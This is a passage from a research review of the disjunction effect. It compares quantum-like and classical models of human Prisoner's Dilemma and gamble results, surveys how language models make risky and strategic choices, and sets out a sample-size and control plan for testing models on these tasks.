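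Broekaert and colleagues acknowledge that classical constraints prevent the Markov and logistic models from producing a disjunction effect in either direction. They add that a Markov model with noise between a person's state of mind and their response might produce the effect, but they did not include such a model in the comparison. Their result is therefore good evidence against simple averaging but much weaker evidence against classical probability.

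Xin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they fitted their Markov model and a quantum-like model to several published Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. Their Markov model did better on fit, BIC and flexibility, and the quantum-like model did not show the disjunction pattern at all for two of the sources. But each set of results consists of only three average rates, and they designed their model after those rates were published.

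Each comparison gave one type of model flexibility that the other lacked. Broekaert and colleagues let the quantum-like model depart from averaging through interference but gave the classical models no way to do so. Xin and colleagues let the process change with the player's knowledge in the Markov model but not in the quantum-like one. A fairer comparison would give both types of model similar flexibility, fit them to data from some of the stakes or from one order of questions, and test them on the rest.

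### Five findings from the Prisoner's Dilemma

Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025), in *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games*, compared eight quantum-like models on five findings. They judged whether each existing model could reproduce each finding, but did not run a common statistical test. The table counts only the models they marked as already able to reproduce a finding.

| Finding | Main result | Models that reproduce it |
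|---|---|---|
| Disjunction effect | Players cooperate more when the opponent's move is unknown | 5 of 8 |
| Predicting before acting | Cooperation fell from 77.5% to 55% in one study and from 62.5% to 42.5% in another | 2 of 8 |
| Order of predicting and acting | Players cooperated 65% of the time when they acted first and 42% when they predicted first | 2 of 8 |
| Predicting in a game with turns | Cooperation by the first player rose from 28% to 55% | 1 of 8 |
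| Considering a promise to someone else | Cooperation with agents who had a cooperative reputation was 47%, against 40% without the promise question | 1 of 8 |

Pothos and Busemeyer's model covers the first three findings, and no other model in the comparison covers more than two. This shows that researchers have mostly built separate models for separate results. Because the comparison includes no classical model, it can't show that quantum-like models explain the findings better than classical ones.

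The two findings about prediction may have a simpler explanation. In the ordinary game, competing pays more whatever the opponent does. In the game with turns, the first player gets 10 by competing, 14 if both players cooperate, and 7 if only the first player cooperates. Players expected about 51% of others to cooperate in reply, so cooperating was worth 0.51 × 14 + 0.49 × 7 = 10.6 on average, slightly more than the 10 from competing. In each game, asking for a prediction therefore moved players towards the option that paid more.

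Busemeyer, Asano and Lu report a similar explanation from the researchers who ran the experiment with turns. The explanation also fits Tversky and Shafir's idea that people often fail to think through the possible outcomes, since asking them for a prediction would prompt them to do so. It gives the direction of both effects, which none of the eight models yet does, but it does not predict exact rates.

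Pothos and Busemeyer's model, with two parameters fitted to the 2006 experiment at Indiana University, gives cooperation rates of 18% when the opponent has competed (9% was observed), 28% when the opponent has cooperated (16% observed) and 35% when the move is unknown (34% observed). Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo's model matches all three observed rates, but it uses three parameters. It also mixes quantum-like and classical Markov processes, and its best fit to Shafir and Tversky's results gives the classical part 81% of the weight.

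New experiments could distinguish the models more clearly. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu propose asking players to predict the opponent's move, choose their own, and then predict again. Models based on standard quantum measurements imply that choosing can change the prediction, whereas a more general quantum model implies that the second prediction will match the first. Players repeating their first prediction would be evidence against the standard models, although a classical model with memory could also explain that result.

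Another useful test would vary the probability that the first bet was won. If the acceptance rates after a known win and a known loss stayed the same, along with the 116° interference angle from Tversky and Shafir's even-chance gamble, the standard quantum-like formula would predict about 51% acceptance when people knew they had a 90% chance of having won, and 63% at 99%. An account based on reasons might instead predict a sharp drop as soon as people stopped being certain. Nasu and Maruyama's model makes no prediction here until someone specifies how acceptance depends on a person's expectation.

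## Direct tests on language models and what an adequate test needs

No one appears to have published a systematic test of the disjunction effect on a language model. Such a test would give a model the known and unknown versions of the gamble, the holiday problem or the Prisoner's Dilemma many times, in separate conversations, and report how often it chose each option. The nearest published work covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and reports scores instead of rates. One score is possible only if the model cooperated most often when it did not know the other player's move. But that model was role-playing invented people through a chain of prompts, which could itself have produced the pattern.

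### The nearest thing to a direct test

Deng and colleagues took three tasks from *Thinking through uncertainty*: the Prisoner's Dilemma in its three versions, Newcomb's problem, and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can pay to learn the opponent's move first. Their score for the first task averages six parts. Three parts compare the model's cooperation rates with the human rates of 37% when the move is unknown, 16% when the opponent has cooperated and 3% when the opponent has competed. Two compare the model's differences in cooperation rate between the unknown condition and each known one with the human differences. The last is the share of the three pairs of conditions that the model's cooperation rates put in the same order as the human rates.

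A model that always competes scores 0.63, 0.84 and 0.97 for the rates and 0.83 and 0.895 for the gaps. It scores 0 for the orderings because its three rates are equal and so have no order. The average is 0.694, which is also what GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-flash each scored when the prompt described no person to imitate.

The payment task supports this reading. Under the same bare prompt, the two models' rates of paying differed from the human rate by 70 and 77 percentage points. Shafir and Tversky's players usually paid, so the models must usually have declined, which makes sense for a player who will compete whatever the opponent has done.

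Deng and colleagues' own method, SPIN, raised Gemini-3-flash's score to 0.913, so the model must have cooperated most often when it did not know the opponent's move, as people do. If it had cooperated no more often in that condition than when it knew the opponent had cooperated, the two rates would have been wrong by at least 21 points in total, as would the gap between them, and at least one ordering would have failed. The score could then have been at most 0.892. If it had cooperated no more often in the unknown condition than when it knew the opponent had competed, the maximum would have been 0.859. None of the other 23 scores in the main comparison is high enough to prove the same pattern.

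SPIN makes three calls to the model. The first turns a description of a person into scores for traits such as uncertainty aversion and reciprocity. The second rates that person's state of mind in each condition, including trust, inner conflict and fear of exploitation. The third receives only those ratings and the task, and makes the choices. The result therefore describes a simulated population, not the model's own choices. An average over different simulated people can show the disjunction pattern even if none of them violates the sure-thing principle. The score is also compatible with both rates that satisfy the disjunction law and rates that violate it.

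The cause of the pattern is also unclear. Averaged over the four models, trust in the unknown condition fell between its levels in the two known conditions, so choices that followed trust alone would have produced no disjunction effect. The higher ratings for conflict may have contributed. The model may also have recognised a famous experiment, since the prompts closely followed the original materials.

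Liu and colleagues, who compiled the task records that Deng and colleagues used, measure agreement differently, by checking whether the same statistical test supports an effect in both the human data and the model's. They describe the models' behaviour across their twelve studies as "polarized, bimodal", meaning that the models' answers piled up at the extremes, whereas human answers clustered around one value. A test of the disjunction effect would need the choice rates themselves, because a single agreement score can hide such behaviour.

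### The 2023 ChatGPT pilot

The first researchers to put the sure-thing principle to a language model were probably Tang and Kejriwal (2023), in *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2*. They wrote two prompts, each with four bets. The user says that they prefer bet A to bet B, then asks "what is my preference involving bet C and bet D?" The second prompt used money:

| Bet | 60% chance | 10% chance | 30% chance |
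|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $500 | $300 | $0 |
| C | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| D | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |

Under Savage's theory, the 30% branch should not matter, because it pays the same in both bets of a pair. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore still prefer the first bet when that branch pays $1,000 instead of nothing. The prompt doesn't test this cleanly, because the 10% branch also improves from $300 in bet B to $500 in bet D. For example, a person might value $300 at 0.5, $500 at 0.9 and $1,000 at 1. Leaving out the shared branch, A is then worth 0.60 and B 0.59, while C is worth 0.60 and D 0.63, so that person can prefer A to B and D to C without violating the theory.

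The prizes in the first prompt were objects. Bet A offered a 60% chance of a car and a 10% chance of a coffee, bet B offered a 60% chance of a computer and a 10% chance of nothing, and both offered a 30% chance of an egg. Bets C and D repeated A and B with a diamond in place of the egg, but D also replaced the 10% chance of nothing with a 10% chance of a computer.

ChatGPT answered poorly. It replied to the first prompt that the preference would depend on how much the user valued diamonds. It ended its reply to the second by saying that a user who valued C more would prefer D, and one who valued D more would prefer C. Tang and Kejriwal judged the first answer incorrect and the second ambiguous.

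Even with cleaner bets, these prompts would not reveal a disjunction effect, because neither varies whether the chooser knows the outcome of an event. They test whether ChatGPT can infer the user's preference from a stated one, and never ask it to choose. Tang and Kejriwal also printed only one reply to each prompt, so there are no choice rates to compare. The pilot is best read as an early record of how badly a chatbot could reason about bets. Models have changed too much since then for its results to apply to current ones.

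### Reasoning benchmarks that come close

*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 61 problems for which a psychological theory predicts how people answer. According to the theory, people treat information as raising a question and settle it as directly as they can, which sometimes leads them to drop possibilities too early. GPT-4 made the predicted human errors on 34% of the problems, compared with 18% for GPT-3.

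The set includes decision problems, but none of the paper's examples presents the same choice with an event known and then unknown, as a test of the disjunction effect would. The examples cover other effects, such as the decoy effect, in which an option that nobody wants makes a similar one more attractive. The paper doesn't list all 61 problems, so one of the others might test for the disjunction effect. Even then, the results wouldn't include choice rates, because Koralus and Wang-Maścianica only marked each decision problem as consistent or inconsistent.

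A later study from the same group, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "disjunction fallacy" for a mistake in logic. Told that a woman is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and then that she is quiet, people wrongly conclude that she must be clever. This mistake is different from both the disjunction effect and the error about probabilities usually called the disjunction fallacy, so the term is misleading for anyone searching for work on the disjunction effect.

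### Cooperation with a similar opponent

Of the three tasks, the Prisoner's Dilemma is the easiest to find in research on language models, but its results are also the easiest to misread. Most of these studies never tell the model the opponent's current move. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), for example, varied the expected number of rounds in games played by six models. In the human experiment it copied, people cooperated about 10% of the time in a single round, far below the 37% in Shafir and Tversky's unknown condition. A cooperation rate from one experiment therefore can't replace a missing condition in another.

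A more serious difficulty is that a model may have a reason to cooperate that applies only when it doesn't know the opponent's move. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to their own, with X ranging from 0 to 100. They asked for each decision ten times. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both competed. If only one competed, that player got 3 and the other got 0.

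When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o competed essentially every time. Six of the nine models always competed at 0% stated similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini competed at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed its answers throughout.

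The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues found that concern for the player's own points was common in every setting, while concern for the total points was mostly absent. At high similarity, up to 96% of the reasoning included the idea that similar players will reach the same decision. Most often, the models assumed that the other player would copy their choice with a probability equal to the stated similarity, and would otherwise compete. Under that assumption, cooperating earns an average of 2 points times the similarity and competing earns 1 point, so cooperating earns more when the similarity is above 50%.

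With the payoffs that Deng and colleagues used, the same rule favours cooperation far sooner. If *s* is the chance that the opponent copies the model:

value of cooperating = *s* × 75 + (1 − *s*) × 25

value of competing = 30

Cooperating is the better choice whenever *s* is above 10%. In a few of Kundu and colleagues' examples, a model assumed instead that an opponent who didn't copy it would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 57% for these payoffs. Under either assumption, a model could cooperate when the opponent's move is unknown and compete once it is told the move, because its own choice then gives no further evidence about what the opponent did. Its answers would look like the disjunction effect, but under Jeffrey's proviso they would not violate the principle.

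Small hints about similarity changed some models' choices. Almost all the models competed when Kundu and colleagues left similarity out, but Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores supposedly based on random coin tosses or die rolls. Describing the opponent as another participant in the same study could also act as a hint.

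Copies of one model tend to choose alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that telling two copies that they were the same model helped them in games that reward matching choices, but could hurt them in games that reward different ones. Kundu and colleagues also cite evidence that more capable models tend to favour treating one's own choice as evidence, so the problem may grow.

A model may infer the opponent's move from its own choice, and an experimenter can control for this in two ways. One is to set the opponent's move by a coin toss before the game, so that no similar reasoner chooses it. The other is to tell the model how similar the opponent is, using the same statement in all three conditions, and to repeat the test at several levels of similarity. If the model cooperates in the unknown condition only when the stated similarity is high, it is probably making this inference rather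 than failing to think through the opponent's moves.

### Models that do not spread their answers

Saturation occurs in both directions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with some models nearly always cooperating and others nearly always competing. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), versions of Falcon, Gemma and Qwen almost always cooperated over repeated rounds, even when their opponents kept changing. Gemma 4 31B nearly always competed in Kundu and colleagues' single game.

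Models have trouble varying their answers even when told to. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told models to output "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each request 100 times in separate calls. When told to output "1" with 45% probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2% of replies. The rate stayed near zero for requested probabilities below 50% and jumped to nearly 100% above that. Raising the temperature to its maximum of 2 had essentially no effect, and the other seven models tested showed the same jump.

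The jump also overrode strong preferences for particular words. At a requested 50%, Gemini preferred "sun" to "moon" and "human" to "alien", and tended to favour whichever word came first. But when Yang and Zhang lowered the request to 49%, Gemini never chose any of its favoured words, even when they came first.

The models failed even though they understood the task. In one prompt, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and the right policy was to assign it to gene A 40% of the time. All five models tested worked out the 40%, then chose gene B almost every time. In a coin-matching game where the right policy was also to mix the two answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again switched abruptly from one answer to the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 varied in ways that were neither an abrupt switch nor correct.

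Asking for many answers in one reply doesn't solve the problem. When Yang and Zhang asked for two decisions, the second often compensated for the first. When they asked for ten, with a target of 15% "1"s, most models gave exactly one "1" in nearly every reply. Independent draws would sometimes have given none, or three or four. Qwen 3 gave no "1"s in 98.8% of replies.

These prompts specified the mixture of answers to produce, whereas a gamble requires the model to choose by preference, so the results don't prove that models will answer the gamble in the same all-or-nothing way. They do suggest that a model may behave at ordinary temperatures much as it would at temperature 0, where a tiny shift in preference can reverse every answer. Such a reversal could still violate the principle, but its size wouldn't indicate how far the preference had shifted.

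Raising the possible loss in the second bet in steps gives a better measure. The first bet stays at a win of $200 or a loss of $100, and the experimenter records the possible loss at which the model stops accepting the second bet in each condition. Suppose it stops at $160 after a win, $150 after a loss and $90 when it doesn't know the result. Between $90 and $150, it accepts after either outcome but refuses when the outcome is unknown, so the size of the effect is $60. If a model's answers are consistent, the sure-thing principle requires the switching point for an unknown result to fall between the other two. This method works even for a model that always gives the same answer to a given question.

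### Designing a full test

No published protocol combines everything that such a test needs, but most of the parts follow from problems that researchers have already met.

The gamble should be the first task, because its outcome depends on a coin, which doesn't reason and can't resemble the model. The holiday problem is worth running both with and without the option to pay for a delay, since the human effect replicated only when that option was available. The test should also include the Prisoner's Dilemma as a comparison, with the controls for similarity described above.

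**Conditions.** Each reply should answer one version of one question in a new conversation, to avoid the carry-over that Broekaert and colleagues found in people. The unknown version should state both possible results, so that it says as much about money as the other versions do. Adding a fourth condition that offers the second bet without a first bet also helps. If a model accepts about as often in this condition as in the unknown one, it may be ignoring the first bet, as Tversky and Shafir's account from prospect theory assumes.

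The original gamble and its results appear in many papers, so a model may have learned the human answer or the textbook warning against it. The experimenter should therefore keep the original text as a separate condition and write new versions with other events, settings and amounts. To make memorised answers less useful, Richardson and colleagues generated 383 logic problems by computer and set them in twelve invented themes, such as an alchemist studying strange substances. An effect that appeared only with the original amounts of $200 and $100 would more likely reflect memory than how the model makes choices.

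In every condition, "accept" and "refuse" should each appear first half the time and carry each answer label half the time.

**Reasoning and models.** An adequate test should run each model with reasoning off and on, where its settings allow, and keep the two sets of results separate. With reasoning on, the experimenter can also check whether the reasoning text considers a win and a loss in turn. If the effect occurs mostly when the text doesn't do this, that would support Tversky and Shafir's explanation, though only as a correlation. The test also needs several model families, because the nine models in Kundu and colleagues' study responded to the same piece of information in at least four different ways.

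A pilot should first use only the known conditions to find stakes that the model usually accepts after both outcomes. At other stakes, the model may refuse everything or accept after only one outcome, and either result would be little help in testing for the disjunction effect. The main test then needs new replies in the known conditions as well as the unknown one. High acceptance rates in a small pilot are partly due to chance, so reusing those replies would make the known rates look too high and could create a false drop in the unknown condition.

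### How many answers and how many wordings

Suppose that a model accepts 60% of the time in a known condition and 50% in the unknown one. The usual formula for the number of replies needed in each condition is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The last term is the square of the difference, so the number of replies needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 replies per condition. The effect also requires the unknown rate to be below both known rates, so 385 is a minimum if the two known rates are close together.

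This formula treats the replies as independent evidence about the question of interest. That holds if the question is how a model responds to one exact prompt. But researchers usually want to know how it responds to a kind of decision, and then the choice of wording adds error that repeating the same prompt cannot reduce.

For example, suppose the true drop from a known condition to the unknown one varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With one wording and 385 replies per condition, the standard error is about 3.6 points from random draws and 15 from the choice of wording, for a total of about 15.4. Using 40 wordings with 10 replies to each takes only 15 more replies per condition, but reduces the error from wording to 15/√40, or about 2.4 points, and the total to about 4.3.

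Using more wordings is even more important if the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Ten identical replies to one prompt then carry little more information than one, so 400 replies to 40 wordings are closer to 40 observations than to 400. Using each wording in all three conditions helps because the experimenter can then compare the conditions within each wording.

A reasonable plan for the gamble might use 40 wordings, four arrangements of labels and order, and three replies to each. That makes 480 replies per condition, or 1,440 for the three main conditions. Testing five models with reasoning on and off would bring the total to 14,400. A single researcher could easily manage this. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a single-author paper, reports 25,920 calls to four models for an experiment with 28 pairs of gambles. The fourth condition, the price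 steps and the other tasks would add to the total, but the experimenter could run them first on fewer models.

### Which results would show the effect

The table applies the criteria from the section on violations to some possible results for the gamble, assuming the results hold across wordings and labels.

| Accept after a win | Accept after a loss | Accept when unknown | What the result would show |
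|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | A clear disjunction effect |
| 95% | 90% | 40% | A violation, since the disjunction law requires at least 85% |
| 69% | 59% | 36% | The human average pattern, but a violation only if the model's preferences are fixed |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | No violation, since the principle allows either answer |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | Consistency at these stakes |
| 60% | 58% | 55% | Too small a drop to interpret with a few hundred replies |

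A drop that appeared only when "refuse" was listed first would reflect a bias towards that position, not a disjunction effect. Testing five models with two reasoning settings on three tasks gives 30 comparisons, and one or two of them could reach the 5% level by chance. The experimenter should therefore say in advance which comparison matters most.

A claim that a model does not show the effect needs as much evidence as a claim that it does. Finding no significant drop is not enough, because a small test will usually miss one even if it exists. Estimating the drop to within 5 percentage points takes about 770 replies per condition when rates are near 50%, before allowing for differences between wordings. If a model always gives the same answer, its switching points are stronger evidence than any number of repeats.

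If a model showed the effect in separate conversations, the next experiment should put all three versions in one conversation. Tversky and Shafir found that people's reversals usually disappear when they see the versions together. If the model's reversals also disappeared, it would resemble people in more than its average rates. If they remained, the account based on missing reasons would be a poor explanation of the model's choices, even if its rates matched the human ones exactly.

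## What other tests of language model choices lead one to expect

Related experiments suggest that a current model that reasons before answering would probably not show the disjunction effect in the gamble, while a model that answers at once might. The holiday problem is harder to predict because no calculation determines the right choice. This evidence is indirect, since none of the studies below compares a model's choices when an event is known with its choices when the event is unknown. They are relevant to two possible causes of the effect, which are that a model could copy human answers or published findings about them, or that it could fail to work through both outcomes before choosing.

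### Preferences and beliefs in earlier models

*Behavioral Economics of AI* tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024 on sixteen questions psychologists had used to find biases in people. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and loss, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates that neglect base rates. Each model answered each question 100 times. The study classed each answer as rational, human-like or neither, where human-like meant that the answer departed from rationality in the way people's answers usually do.

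Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. On preferences, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

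It isn't clear which trend applies to the disjunction effect. The effect is an inconsistency in preferences, which suggests that stronger models should show more of it. But if it comes from a failure to think through two cases, it is more like the belief questions, on which stronger models did better.

One of the preference questions is fairly close to the gamble. In the first scenario, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both scenarios, the person ends up with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second, because they ignore the money they have already received. Tversky and Shafir's account from prospect theory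 similarly assumes that people ignore the first bet when they don't know its result. The published counts suggest that Claude 3 Opus usually chose as most people do, although both scenarios were in the same prompt.

### Reasoning and conversational models

None of those twelve models had been trained in extended reasoning, as is now common, and that training seems to matter a great deal. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between risky options. They started from three pairs of options and varied their order, whether they were framed as gains or losses, and the kind of explanation they asked for. Some prompts stated the probabilities, while others listed a series of past payoffs.

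The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models, chose much like a player who always takes the option with the highest average payoff. Their choices had a correlation with that player's of between 0.86 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the human answers, with a correlation of only 0.42.

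The second bet in Tversky and Shafir's gamble is worth $50 on average (half of $200 minus half of $100) whether the player won the first bet, lost it or doesn't know. A player who maximises the average payoff would therefore accept in all three conditions and show no disjunction effect. If reasoning models treat the gamble as they treated these options, they will probably accept 100% of the time in every condition.

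Conversational models are harder to predict because their choices changed with the order of the options and with the gain or loss framing, while reasoning models were nearly unaffected by either. A conversational model could easily answer differently after "you have lost $100" than after "you have won $200", but that alone doesn't imply that it would accept the next bet less often when the result is unknown.

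Ge and colleagues trace the difference to training in mathematical reasoning. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with that training behaved like the reasoning group, while the ordinary version behaved like the conversational one. But asking a conversational model to explain its choice mathematically often made its choices less rational than asking for a one-sentence explanation. The study used only three basic pairs of options, so it can't show how widely the division holds.

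### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Reasoning models can still contradict themselves from one conversation to the next. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, the paper based on 25,920 model calls, tests for preference reversal, a pattern psychologists found in people in the 1970s. Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of $10 and another offers a 25% chance of $32, so both are worth $8 on average. People often choose the first but ask a higher price to sell the second.

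The experiment covered Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Every choice and every price came from a separate conversation. If *c* is the share of choices that favour the safer gamble and *v* is the share of price comparisons that favour it, the chance that a choice and a price comparison disagree is:

inconsistency = *c* × (1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*) × *v*

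With *c* at 80% and *v* at 35%, for example, the inconsistency is 59%.

In the main prompt format, inconsistency averaged 48.4% across the four models at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. A model that answered at random would be inconsistent half the time, but equally often in each direction. These models mostly erred in the same direction as people. At the lowest settings, they chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the reverse in 9.5%.

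Some of this disagreement could arise because replies reflect different preferences, the problem that the disjunction law addresses for known and unknown conditions. The paper therefore also reports the least disagreement that the two shares allow, the gap between *c* and *v*. This minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. More reasoning reduced the total inconsistency by over a third but the minimum by only about a fifth.

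This is indirect evidence about the disjunction effect, and the two effects may have different causes. Asking for a choice may draw attention to the probabilities, and asking for a price may draw attention to the prizes, but the model makes a choice in all three versions of a disjunction test. The result still shows that a model with reasoning on need not have one stable ranking of gambles.

### Whether stated probabilities guide choices

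To work through an unknown event, a model needs to estimate how likely each outcome is and make a choice that follows from the estimate. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this link with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings). They asked each model how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate conversation, what diagnosis it would make. They used four medical tasks with 200 cases each.

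In all 16 combinations of model and task, knowing the model's diagnosis as well as its stated probability made it easier to predict whether the patient was ill. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the others. It would not have helped if the stated probability captured everything behind the diagnosis, so the stronger models' stated probabilities were a good but incomplete guide to their diagnoses.

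The same study also tested whether the models' beliefs followed the law of total probability. The researchers asked for the chance of illness without some fact about the patient, then for the chance given each possible value of that fact, and for how likely each value was. The gap between the first answer and the weighted average of the conditional answers was usually much larger for the language models than for a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Reasoning models did not consistently do better. An answer can miss the average and still lie between the conditional answers, so these errors do not amount to a disjunction effect, even in beliefs. They show that a model's estimate when a fact is unknown need not be the average of its estimates when the fact is known.

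In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found more coherence. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of up to 500 cases in medicine, the party game Werewolf and forecasting the results of experiments. For the strongest models, a single number inferred from some of the answers, which they interpret as a degree of belief, predicted the other answers well. They also described the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. When the prompt described a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act. This difference was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model shown.

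Smolin and Wilder also had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This supports using the disjunction law for models that reason.

A different problem is that a model's choice can depend on how the options are labeled when the prompt doesn't state the model's belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares a model's internal beliefs about an opponent with its moves. When the best reply was labeled "A", the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it did less well when the best reply was labeled "B". Writing the belief into the prompt made the choice less dependent on the label.

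This could create a false disjunction effect, because the known conditions state the outcome and the unknown condition doesn't. Suppose a model accepts 90% of the time in both known conditions, whatever the labels, but always picks "A" when the outcome is unknown. If "accept" is labeled "A" half the time, the acceptance rates will be 90%, 90% and 50%. The 50% rate breaks the disjunction law, which requires at least 80%, although the model's preference between the bets may not have changed. Looking at the two labelings separately would reveal the problem.

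### Copying human answers

Imitation is the first way a language model could come to show a disjunction effect. Language models learn from human writing, which includes both accounts of ordinary decisions and research papers about biases. A model might decline the gamble when the result is unknown because people do so in the texts it learned from.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, showed that descriptions of human behaviour can change the choices of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and measured it roughly as the ratio of gain to loss at which a model starts to accept an even-chance bet. A ratio of 1 means gains and losses count equally, and a ratio of 2 means the possible gain must be twice the possible loss.

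With no paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's loss aversion ratio was about 1.09. It rose to 1.79 when the prompt contained the abstract of a review reporting strong loss aversion in people, and was 1.04 with an abstract reporting almost none. Qwen's ratio varied less, from 1.17 with the first abstract to 1.05 with the second. GPT-4o's ratio also shifted toward the reported findings when the prompt contained the full papers, although they describe loss aversion as a bias.

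The prompt told the models to answer using only the supplied text, so part of this shift may come from following that instruction. Another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments gives better evidence of copying. Its prompt described the results of an invented experiment and asked whether the model itself would accept each bet. Qwen's ratio was 1.74 when the invented participants disliked losses and about 0.94 when they didn't. The results were almost the same whether the invented experiment had 43 participants or 10,583, which suggests that the models followed the reported choices regardless of how reliable they were.

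*Behavioral Economics of AI* reports a similar result. The study gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's main findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. On three questions related to prospect theory, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and the share of human-like answers rose by about 20. The study suggests that too much information interfered with the models' reasoning. The models may instead have copied from the summary, and the data don't separate the two explanations.

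These experiments put the human findings in the prompt. A disjunction test would normally leave them out, so a model could copy them only from its training data, where any one paper is a tiny part of the text. Such copying is plausible for a gamble this well known, though a model might equally have learned that later experiments mostly failed to reproduce the result.

Copying also became weaker when it cost money. In a test with two invented currencies of equal value, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models which one people preferred. The models chose a guaranteed payment in that currency, but not in the other, in 37.5% of cases when doing so cost nothing and in 17% when it halved the expected payoff. Refusing Tversky and Shafir's bet gives up $50 on average, so a model might copy people less readily there than in a decision with no obvious cost.

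### Failing to work through both outcomes

The second route is the one Tversky and Shafir proposed for people. When the result is unknown, the model never considers a win and a loss in turn.

Models that answer directly make related mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models descriptions of cases such as a student who might drop out. In one version, unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to help a student who then dropped out cost 1,000, so support was the better choice whenever the chance of dropping out was above 100/1,100, or about 9%. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated.

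Larger models do better but not perfectly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.5 the relevant probabilities and asked only for the best action. It chose correctly 87% to 90% of the time with reasoning off, and reliably with medium reasoning. The model had to weigh two possible states of the world, much as in the unknown condition, but the study had no matching version in which the state was known.

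A model that fails to consider both outcomes will show the disjunction effect only if it also refuses the second bet when considering that bet alone. The bet's possible gain is twice its possible loss, so a model with a loss-aversion ratio below 2 should accept. On Yechiam and Tarabeih's averages, GPT-4o would accept even after reading the abstract that made it most averse to losses, so it could ignore the first bet entirely and still show no effect. Their estimates come from bets with a $6 gain, and larger stakes might change them. A test with a larger possible loss would be more likely to reveal a failure to consider both outcomes, provided the model still accepts the second bet both when told it won the first and when told it lost.

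### What reasoning could change

Explicit reasoning should help with the second route, because the model can write out its choice after a win and after a loss before it gives a final answer. It won't necessarily remove copying, because a model could recognise the experiment while reasoning and give the answer it associates with people, or produce a plausible justification for an answer it was already likely to give.

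Several results fit the first half of this argument. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found that a prompt setting out the steps of the calculation cut contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% for the three more capable of the small models they tested. The other three still failed 15% to 50% of the time. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a four-step procedure that began by listing every possible outcome did not make the older models more rational. Instructions to work through the cases may help only a model that can already carry them out.

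The evidence that copying survives reasoning is weaker. The preference reversals that remained at the highest reasoning settings were mostly in the direction usually seen in people, as one would expect if the models were copying. But they could equally come from the different demands of choosing and pricing. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test reasoning models, so their results don't show whether reasoning would have reduced the imitation.

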